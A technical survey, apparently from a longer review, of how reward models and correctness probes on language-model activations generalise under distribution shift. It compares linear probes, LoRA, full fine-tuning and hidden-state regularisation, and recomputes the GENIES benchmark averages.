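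*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) fits a logistic-regression probe at every layer and selects the layer using only unshifted programming problems. To score the probe on those same problems, it selects the layer on four fifths of them and measures accuracy on the remaining fifth, over 20 random splits. Selecting the layer and scoring the probe on the same data could inflate the unshifted accuracy, which would make the drop under a shift look larger than it is.

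### Attention heads and causal tests

A probe can read from several heads or layers instead of relying on one layer. In GENIES, Clymer and colleagues chose the heads and layers that best classified the source examples. Mass Mean Shift uses 48 of LLaMA-30B's 3,120 heads (about 1.5%), and LAT uses 16 of its 60 layers (about a quarter). Both methods average over the heads or layers they keep, which limits the effect of one bad choice.

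Selecting heads on the source domain uses no target labels, but it favors any head that separates the better source answers from the worse ones, whatever feature that head tracks. If the better source answers are shorter, heads that track length can score as well as heads that track quality, and averaging 48 heads won't remove the length cue. Scoring the heads on a held-out source domain, as in step 2 above, would be a simple improvement.

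Marks and Tegmark instead looked for the hidden states that affect whether the model labels a statement true. As in their test of probe directions, the prompt contained two labelled statements and a third for the model to label, here the false "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "TRUE".

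In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The first was at the name of the city, where the two prompts differ. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the hidden states already encode the model's answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. Marks and Tegmark probed this third group at its deepest layer, layer 15 of 40.

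This test avoids features that separate the labels but don't influence the model. However, it can't always distinguish truth from related features, since replacing Chicago with Toronto also makes the city and country more closely associated. It is also hard to apply to the cooking data because it needs pairs of texts that match token by token except at one spot, and two answers to the same question rarely do. A developer could make such pairs by changing one word in a good answer, for example from "rinse" to "stir", but probes chosen this way might work only for single-word errors.

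### Which token carries the judgment

When Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the last word of a statement instead of at the full stop after it, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements that ended in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Reading the full stop brings in less of this variation because it is the same token in every statement. However, in LLaMA-2-70B, information about the statement collected at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

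*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) instead strips the full stop and reads the last token of the answer. That token is part of a number in the mathematics data, part of an actor's name in the film data and an option letter in the out-of-distribution tasks. Moving a probe from the mathematics data to the out-of-distribution tasks therefore changes the type of token as well as the task, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. A developer can reduce this problem by ending every answer with the same short text and reading the same token of that text.

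To find the exact answer within a long response, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a separate extraction step. It then considers four tokens: the first and last tokens of the exact answer, and the ones just before and after it. This works for questions with a short answer, such as a name or date. But a proof problem usually states the conclusion, so the argument leading to it is what needs to be judged.

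Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested which part of the text matters for predicting whether an answer by Qwen3.5-9B is correct. They trained small neural networks on data from the question, the answer and any retrieved passages, then blanked out one part at a time and retrained. Removing the answer's tokens lowered AUROC the most, but only by about 0.02 with retrieved passages and 0.01 without. Removing the question or the passages lowered it by at most 0.006.

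These losses are surprisingly small. The hidden states of the question's tokens can't contain information about the answer, because the answer comes later, so much of the remaining signal probably reflects how hard the question is for the model. Some may also come from the attention data, which record how strongly the answer's tokens attend to the question. Question difficulty helps predict whether a single answer is right, but a reward model compares two answers to the same question, which is equally hard for both. A good AUROC for predicting correctness across questions therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model.

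Pooling is a way to avoid choosing a token. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all n tokens before the probe reads them. Since the probe is linear,

w · [(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n] = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n,

so the score is simply the average of the scores that the probe would give each token. This reduces noise when the quality of an answer shows throughout, as with a rude or rambling reply. It works less well for a proof with one bad step. If the step takes up 30 of 600 tokens and lowers the score of each by 2, the pooled score falls by only 0.1. The last token has no such dilution, but it helps only if the model has carried the error forward to the end.

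*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared probes trained on the last token, on the average of all tokens and on each token separately, and chose the average. But it tested every probe on averages, which favours probes trained on them. Its main data are also short statements, where dilution from averaging is a minor problem.

Pooling can also combine different kinds of signal. Liu and colleagues combined the hidden states from layer 17 with token probabilities, attention patterns and the size of each layer's contributions. They trained on three datasets of questions that take several steps and tested on three datasets of simpler questions. With retrieved passages, the extra signals raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.932 on questions like the training data. The gains were larger on two of the new datasets, from 0.880 to 0.896 and from 0.910 to 0.930. So extra signals can help more on new datasets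 than on questions like the training data, though these detectors are nonlinear and learned from 30,000 questions.

The text around the answer also affects what a token's activations contain. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct before showing the statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. The developer therefore has to use the same wording for the source and the target. Asking the question often helped transfer. At layer 25, probes fitted on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

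The GENIES results are less encouraging. Clymer and colleagues report that LAT's average differential elicitation was 9% with the plain prompt and 4% with the prompt about instruction-following. They also read a different token with each prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether the wording or the token caused the difference.

### Reading a judge's reasoning

A model that reasons before it judges offers many more tokens to read. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tried this on the novelty of research ideas. Its benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 machine-learning ideas, each with related papers and a human novelty score from 1 to 5. When prompted directly, six proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave arguments similar to the human experts' but mostly chose scores near the middle of the scale. Their macro-F1 was between 15.1 and 17.1 out of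 100.

The model first reasons about the idea, with the five categories described in words so that it doesn't settle on a number. A logistic-regression probe then reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the reasoning and predicts one of the five categories. Finally, the program adds that category's description to the text, and the model writes a justification for it.

Schopf and colleagues tested nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probe with zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with one example per category, chain-of-thought prompting (which asks for reasoning before the verdict), four published prompting methods and LoRA fine-tuning. The probe had the highest macro-F1 on all nine models. Its average relative gain over the best alternative was 22.3%, or roughly 4 points, since the probe's own average is about 22. LoRA often did better than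 prompting.

The table shows the probe's macro-F1 when it reads different tokens. The last column is the average over five positions in the final response.

| Model | First reasoning token | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last reasoning token | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.3 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18.9 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
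| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 19.2 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.5 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| Average | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 |

The last reasoning token scores best on average, and is the best of the ten positions for five of the nine models. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the judgment forms gradually during the reasoning. The averages don't fit that account well, because the first reasoning token, which comes before the model has reasoned, scores second best, and the positions in between have lower, roughly equal scores. Schopf and colleagues also use test-set scores to justify reading the last reasoning token. Choosing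 one position for all nine models limits how much this inflates the results, but they should have made the choice on validation data.

All these scores are low. Guessing at random among five equally common categories would give a macro-F1 of about 20, and slightly less if some categories were rarer. Part of the probe's lead probably comes from using the whole scale, since a judge that never gives a 1 or a 5 gets a lower macro-F1. The probe was no better than zero-shot prompting on mean absolute error, the average distance from the human score, and was usually slightly worse, at 1.0 to 1.1 points compared with 0.9 to 1.0. Schopf and colleagues point out that this measure favors judges that stay near the middle of the scale, but a probe that detected novelty reliably should do well on both measures.

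Schopf and colleagues also didn't compare layers. They read the last one because earlier work had found that it performed well and common software makes it easy to extract. They trained and tested on ideas from the same benchmark, so the results don't show whether the probe would work on a different kind of data. The cooking developer could test that by having the model reason about each answer, fitting a probe at the last reasoning token and trying it on the textbook proofs. This would take more compute than reading the answers directly, since the models in the study averaged between 58 and 1,056 tokens of reasoning per idea.

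## Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Unlike a probe, full fine-tuning and LoRA change the hidden states. This usually raises accuracy on new cooking answers, but it helps on the proofs only if the model has learned to separate good answers from bad ones by a property that also separates good proofs from bad ones.

### Training a reward head

The procedure is the same for full fine-tuning and LoRA, except for which weights the optimiser may change:

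1. Remove the output layer and replace it with a vector w of small random numbers, one for each entry of the last hidden state.
2. Run the prompt with the good answer and again with the bad one. Take the hidden state at the last token each time, and compute the scores w·h_good and w·h_bad.
3. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss from the two scores, and average it over a batch of pairs.
4. Find the slope of the loss with respect to each trainable weight, and move the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.
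5. Repeat with new batches, save checkpoints along the way, and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out source pairs.

Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B this way. They point out that a randomly initialized head has no initial bias toward good or bad responses, so swapping the labels would train the model to reward the bad ones.

If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct preference, the slopes of the loss for one pair are

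- for w: −(1 − p)(h_good − h_bad)
- for h_good: −(1 − p)w
- for h_bad: (1 − p)w.

A logistic-regression probe on paired differences follows only the first slope, and fine-tuning adds the other two. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights beneath the head so that the hidden states of good answers move in the direction of w and those of bad answers move the opposite way. Early in training, w is still close to random, so these movements can distort features that would have been useful.

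### The low-rank update

Full fine-tuning can change each weight matrix in any way, while LoRA is limited to what its two thin matrices can express. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is the frozen original weight matrix, with m rows and n columns. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. A reduces an incoming vector of n numbers to r numbers, and B expands these to m. When the rank r is 16, the correction can depend on only 16 features of its input, each a weighted sum of the n numbers. The constant α scales the correction.

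The developer starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins exactly as it was before tuning. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. Only B changes in the first step, because A's gradient is zero while B is zero.

A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix in Llama-3.2-1B has 4,194,304 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536, or 1.6% as many.

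Low-rank adapters mainly save memory during training. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each trainable weight. At four bytes per number, these take up about 15 gigabytes for all the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, and about 0.14 gigabytes for rank-16 adapters on every matrix in its layers. Clymer and colleagues saved more memory by also storing the frozen weights in four bits, a combination called QLoRA.

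### Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning, which disagree. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but on a much smaller model it averaged 2 points lower over more than 100 tasks. It fell further behind on code and mathematics. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in settings. For example, adapters on only two of the attention matrices did worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it.

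In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which models classified a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. They used two models with 400 million parameters and the same pretraining data: an encoder, in which every token can draw on the whole text, and a decoder, which processes text from left to right, like LLaMA. They trained each model on 29,095 examples, in most cases with 15 random seeds. The preset learning rates, which followed earlier work, were 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts.

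| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | Preset | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Decoder, classification head | Preset | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 |
| Decoder, written verdict | Preset | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 |
| Decoder, written verdict and reason | Preset | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 |
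| Encoder, classification head | Searched | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

For the last row, Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates per method on validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate. Compared with that rate, the preset rate had lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points but LoRA's by 3.4. At five times the preset rate, full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%, while LoRA fell to 68.0%. At their best rate, the two methods were equivalent within a 2-point margin fixed before any of the runs.

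That result is for the encoder, and the decoder with a classification head is closer to a typical reward model. Alderete and colleagues didn't search the decoder's learning rates, but one result hints that the same thing happens there. At half the preset rate, the LoRA decoder with a written verdict scored 1.67 points higher, which would close most of its gap with full fine-tuning if the full fine-tuning score stayed the same. They also multiplied BA by α/√r instead of α/r, which made the correction four times as strong and may be partly why the preset rate was too high for LoRA.

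The adapters in GENIES also trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Clymer and colleagues copied this rate from the QLoRA paper for all the LLaMA models and searched for a rate only for the smaller OpenLLaMA-3B. Results from a 400-million-parameter classifier don't reliably indicate the best rate for LLaMA-30B, but LoRA might have scored higher in GENIES if they had searched for a rate for the LLaMA models too.

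The models trained at preset learning rates also give some evidence about transfer. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, full fine-tuning scored 69.6% to LoRA's 63.8% on the encoder, and 56.5% to 54.5% on the decoder with a classification head. Putting the original test prompts in capitals widened full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder by 4.2 points, but on the decoder LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. Neither method was consistently more robust, and better learning rates might shrink the differences.

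Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict made a larger difference, raising its accuracy on WildJailbreak from 55.7% to 69.0%. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at test time, so the benefit must come from training. On the original test set, a fixed sentence of the same length gave no benefit, while reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain. A developer could try training a reward model to write reasons as well as score answers, though Alderete and colleagues tested only safety classifiers.

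LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights differently even when they reach the same accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed weight matrices into directions, each with a strength, and compared them before and after tuning. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions still closely resembled the original ones. LoRA added strong directions that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. These appeared in LLaMA2-7B with adapters up to at least rank 256, but not in a mathematics model with rank 2,048.

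LoRA usually preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task, but with some choices of α and learning rate it preserved less. Weakening the intruder dimensions restored much of the model's ability to predict pretraining text and barely lowered accuracy on the new task. None of these models was a reward model, and predicting ordinary text is a different skill from judging a proof. But the results are another reason to search LoRA's settings before drawing conclusions about the method.

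### A linear head or token probabilities

A developer can also do without a reward head and compute the score from the tuned model's token probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the tuned model, π_ref is the original and β is a constant. The score resembles likelihood scoring, except that it measures how much tuning has raised an answer's probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chat models on preferences, trains this kind of reward model implicitly. Razin and colleagues compared these implicit reward models with ones that use a linear head, and worked out why the implicit ones depend more on the exact words of an answer.

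Suppose the answers about rice are single words, with "rinse" preferred and "stir" rejected. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose also that only the output layer trains and the hidden states stay fixed. The output layer has one row of weights for each token. Training on this pair changes the rows for "rinse" and "stir" but not those for "wash" and "boil". The scores of "wash" and "boil" therefore stay equal, and the reward model can't rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token training answers and fixed hidden states, accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

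Training can also lower the score of a good answer. Suppose the model gives "rinse" a probability of 0.5, "wash" 0.4 and "stir" 0.1. A small training step adds s to the input for "rinse" and subtracts s from the input for "stir" in the softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, their logarithms change by about 0.6s for "rinse", −0.4s for "wash" and −1.4s for "stir". "Wash" loses probability although it means nearly the same as "rinse".

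With a linear head, the same step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h_new · (h_rinse − h_stir).

If the hidden state for "wash" is more like the one for "rinse" than the one for "stir", the score for "wash" rises. The head can therefore generalise to words that never appeared in training if the language model already represents their meanings in similar ways.

In a controlled experiment with longer answers, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both were 100% accurate on the original answers. On paraphrases, the model with a linear head was still 100% accurate, while the probability-based model was right only about 2% of the time.

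The gaps on ordinary preference data are mostly smaller, and one is in the opposite direction. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of six fully fine-tuned language models.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
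| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind of data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The theory explains why the linear head does better when the wording changes, but not why the probability-based version does 10 points better when the training data are chat and the test data are mathematics and code (the third row). Razin and colleagues leave that question open. The move from cooking to proofs is more like the shift from chat to mathematics and code than a change of wording, so the developer has a good reason to test both versions.

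A reward model based on token probabilities can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are hard to find but easy to check. The probability-based model recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, but couldn't generate a single correct one. This is evidence against an earlier explanation for the weaker results of token probabilities, which was that such a model has to learn both skills.

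### How overfitting to the source shows

In GENIES, LoRA training usually converged within 50 steps, or about two and a half passes through the training set, and then began to overfit. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss limits how much the model memorises individual pairs but doesn't prevent it from relying on length, because a length cue present throughout the source data works just as well on held-out source pairs.

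Adding six target pairs to the training set greatly raised accuracy on one of the sycophancy tests, which also helps to explain the failures. Six pairs can hardly teach a new skill, so the model could probably already tell the answers apart, but the source data didn't determine which feature to use.

By contrast, the model still preferred short answers even when the training data included a 10% mix of pairs in which the longer answer was better. But the training loss fell almost to zero, so the model cannot have relied on length alone, or it would have got every added pair wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions instead of giving up the length rule.

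Clymer and colleagues also name the long-answer set as a target on which six examples completely changed the result, which contradicts this evidence about the same shift. Their account of the 10% mix is more detailed and includes training curves, so it is probably the correct one. If so, a few exceptions weaken a length cue as little in LoRA as they do in a mass-mean probe.

Collecting more source data can help less than regularising the model's hidden states. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports RewardBench scores for reward models trained on a general preference collection. The small model Gemma-2B-it with a plain reward head averaged 64.5% accuracy after training on 40,000 pairs and 68.2% after 400,000, but its accuracy on the Reasoning category fell from 64.8% to 57.9%. GRM, which also regularises the hidden states, averaged 69.5%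 with only 40,000 pairs.

These figures come from an earlier paper. When Zhou and colleagues retrained GRM with 40,000 pairs, it scored 73.0%, so results for the same method can differ by several points. Their addition encourages the model to give similar scores to an answer before and after each likely next token, and raised accuracy to 75.8%.

### Penalising drift in the hidden states

ANCHOR, which Le and colleagues introduced in May 2026, penalises changes to the hidden states directly. They evaluated the method on three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on pairs from all three datasets in its group. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the UltraFeedback preferences come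 from GPT-4 instead of people.

The main experiments deliberately use imperfect labels. A small model trains on half of the source data with the original labels, which Le and colleagues call gold labels. It then labels the other half, and a larger model trains on those labels. One pair of models is Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the other is Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, all trained with rank-16 LoRA. If the small model gives a probability q that the first answer is better and the large model gives p, the large model's loss is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

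To compute the penalty, ANCHOR runs each answer through a frozen copy of the original large model as well. For an answer with T tokens and hidden states of d numbers, the drift is

D = [‖h₁ − h₁′‖² + … + ‖h_T − h_T′‖²] / (dT),

where h is a hidden state in the model being tuned and h′ is its counterpart in the frozen copy. The training loss becomes

preference loss + λ(D_first + D_second),

with λ = 10⁻⁴. The standard version compares the last layer only and adds about 14% to training time.

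Le and colleagues also tried simpler ways to limit fine-tuning:

- Early stopping uses the checkpoint that does best on source validation data.
- A smaller rank, 8 instead of 16, restricts what the adapter can change.
- L2-SP penalises the distance between the tuned weights and the original weights.
- Weight interpolation multiplies the trained adapter by a number below 1.

The table compares full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters on models trained on HelpSteer3. Each entry is the large model's accuracy minus the small model's on the same test set, in percentage points. H3 is HelpSteer3, AH is Anthropic Helpful and UF is UltraFeedback.

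| Method | Llama, H3 | Llama, AH | Llama, UF | Qwen, H3 | Qwen, AH | Qwen, UF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 | −3.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | −3.8 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Rank 8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| Interpolation (0.75) | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| L2-SP (10⁻⁴) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 | – | – | – |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 | −2.6 | 4.7 |

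Every restriction improved transfer to both new datasets on Llama, but early stopping, the smaller rank and interpolation all made it worse on Qwen, so training less is not a reliable remedy. Keeping the weights close to the original (L2-SP) had a different effect from keeping the hidden states close (ANCHOR). L2-SP beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but gained only half as much on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues also tried applying the penalty halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. Applying it at the last layer gave higher accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, though some differences were small. Of the three values of λ they tried, the smallest was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so an even smaller value might work better. A stronger penalty kept the hidden states closer to the original but left the model less able to learn the preferences.

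To check whether less drift preserves useful information, they froze the tuned Llama models and fitted linear probes to the gold HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was 55.1% accurate with ordinary training and 60.0% with ANCHOR. On UltraFeedback, the difference was only 0.9 points. These results support the idea that ordinary training makes some transferable information harder to read, but running the same probe on the untuned model would have tested this more directly.

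Across all the datasets, ANCHOR's average advantage over ordinary training was a modest 0.9 points. It did better on 17 of the 24 combinations of model family, source and target. Its largest advantage, 6.7 points, was with Llama on the shift from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, which is included in the table of controls.

Le and colleagues also measured how far each model fell short of a large model trained on the target's own gold labels. The average shortfall on unseen datasets was 6.4 points with ordinary training, 5.5 with ANCHOR, and 5.2 for a large model trained on gold labels from the source. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the shortfall caused by imperfect labels, but most of the total shortfall remains even when the source labels are correct. Because the cooking labels are reliable, the developer mainly faces this remaining shortfall, and these results don't show that ANCHOR would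 reduce it.

With gold source labels, the average shortfall calculated from the published accuracies is much larger on helpfulness (8.4 points) than on harmlessness (2.0 points). On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on gold labels from RAIL scored about 7 points higher than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so the accuracy from training on the target isn't an upper limit here either.

With Qwen, ANCHOR failed to improve transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The small model and ordinary training both scored 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while ANCHOR scored 56.8%. Applying the penalty to the middle layers or making it stronger lowered accuracy further. Imperfect labels weren't the main cause, because even with gold HelpSteer3 labels the large model reached only 58.4%, compared with 71.3% when it trained on Anthropic Helpful.

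Another method, SEAM, did much better on this pair. It has the untuned large model write reasons based on general principles, and the small model then chooses the labels. SEAM reached 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, but only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, where ANCHOR reached 76.1%. The large model could evidently learn to judge Anthropic's pairs better than it did from the HelpSteer3 labels. Le and colleagues compared four methods in their main experiments: ordinary training, a variant that rewards confident predictions, SEAM and ANCHOR. The methods' ranking on HelpSteer3 is the exact reverse of their ranking on Anthropic Helpful, so a developer with only source labels would have picked the wrong method here.

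## Comparing the methods on the same shifts

GENIES is the broadest test of prompting, probes and LoRA on the same shifts, and a mass-mean probe ranks first in its published results. Most of that lead comes from two of the fifteen shifts. Smaller studies suggest that the best method depends on the kind of shift and on the source data. GENIES doesn't test full fine-tuning, which can beat a probe trained on the same pairs.

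### The published ranking

The table gives Clymer and colleagues' results for LLaMA-30B. They measured in-distribution accuracy by fitting and testing each method on the same kind of data, then averaging over the fifteen targets. The failure tests are the subset of the 69 shifts designed to test for a specific failure. Prompt-tuning, the only method not introduced earlier, trains a few vectors that go in front of the prompt and leaves the model's weights frozen.

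| Method | Differential elicitation, 15 shifts | Differential elicitation, failure tests | In-distribution accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 14% | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| LAT, plain prompt | 9% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Contrastive arithmetic (CRA) | 9% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| LAT, instruction-following prompt | 4% | 11% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| CCS | 4% | 16% | 0.53 | – |
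| LoRA | 4% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Few-shot prompting | 1% | 0% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Zero-shot judgment | 0% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random choice | −1% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.34 |

LoRA is the most accurate method on familiar data, 8 points ahead of Mass Mean Shift, but its differential elicitation is only a third as high. Prompt-tuning matches LAT on familiar data but trails it by 10 points under a shift. A developer who picked the most accurate method on new cooking answers would therefore pick LoRA and, judging by these figures, do worse on the proofs.

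The four labelled methods that read activations rank in nearly the same order on familiar data as under a shift. Clymer and colleagues suggest that these methods bring out much the same representation and differ mainly in how well they do it. Four methods are weak evidence for this, especially since two of them are the same method with different prompts.

The scores in the failure tests column can be misleading. CCS scores highest there, although it is right on only 53% of familiar pairs and its score is within 0.14 of chance on each of the fifteen benchmark shifts. CCS and random choice, which scores 8%, both do well on the failure tests because the zero-shot baseline is often worse than chance.

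Calibration error measures how far a method's probabilities are from the share of pairs it gets right. Clymer and colleagues sort the predictions into five bins by probability and compare the two numbers in each bin. The probes have lower errors than LoRA, but the logistic curve that Clymer and colleagues fitted to the probes' scores helped lower them. Fitting the same kind of curve to LoRA's scores would make the comparison fairer. An error of 0.30 is also large in absolute terms, since a probe with that error might give an average probability of 90% to choices that are right 60% of the time.

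### Recounting the fifteen shifts

Clymer and colleagues also publish the differential elicitation for each shift, so readers can check the averages. In the table, "general mix" is the mixture of general instructions and exam questions, and the difference is Mass Mean Shift minus LoRA.

| Source → target | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift | Difference | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History textbook → history fiction | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
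| General mix → Spanish answers | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Mathematics → Reddit comments | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Visual puzzles → history | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Easy code → hard code | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Easy instructions → hard instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| General mix → visual puzzles | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| General mix → ranking puzzles | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
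| Low-quality → high-quality answers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Short answers → long answers | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| General mix → wrong_arc | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| General mix → truthful_qa | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| General mix → sycophancy_mimicry | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| General mix → survival_influence | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| General mix → reward_seeking | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
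| Sum | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Sum divided by 15 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.017 |

The averages don't match the published ones. LoRA averages 8.0% instead of 4%, and Mass Mean Shift 14.5% instead of 12%. LAT with the plain prompt averages 10.1%, contrastive arithmetic 9.7%, CCS 7.0% and random choice 1.7%, all higher than published. Rounding can't explain the difference, because rounding each entry to two decimals moves an average by at most half a point. Leaving out a single shift can't either, since LoRA's average over any fourteen of the shifts is at least 6%. Clymer and colleagues don't explain it. The top methods stay in the same order, but Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA falls from 8 points to 6.5.

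LoRA scores higher on eight of the fifteen shifts and Mass Mean Shift on seven. The median difference is −0.01, slightly in LoRA's favour. The Mass Mean Shift probe has the higher average because of two shifts, from short to long answers and from the general mix to sycophancy_mimicry. Without them, both methods average 0.10.

Dropping the probe's two best results is no fairer than keeping only those two. The count of eight to seven is also weak evidence, because on eight of the fifteen shifts the two methods are within 0.04 of each other, a gap that sampling error alone could produce. Of the seven larger gaps, five favour the probe. But if the fifteen shifts are a sample of those a developer might meet, the standard error of the probe's 6.5-point lead is about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from −4 to 17. These results don't show which method is better on average, even before allowing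 for the selection of shifts on which LoRA had done badly.

The length shift contributes almost two thirds of the total difference. Random guessing would score 0.52 on it, so Mass Mean Shift's 0.63 is only a little better than chance. From the definition of the score, we can infer that the probe chose the better answer in roughly 56 to 61% of pairs. LoRA scored 0.00, the same as likelihood scoring, which was right on about a fifth of pairs at most. The probe did better than LoRA here because it avoided LoRA's strong preference for short answers, though it had hardly learned to recognise good long ones.

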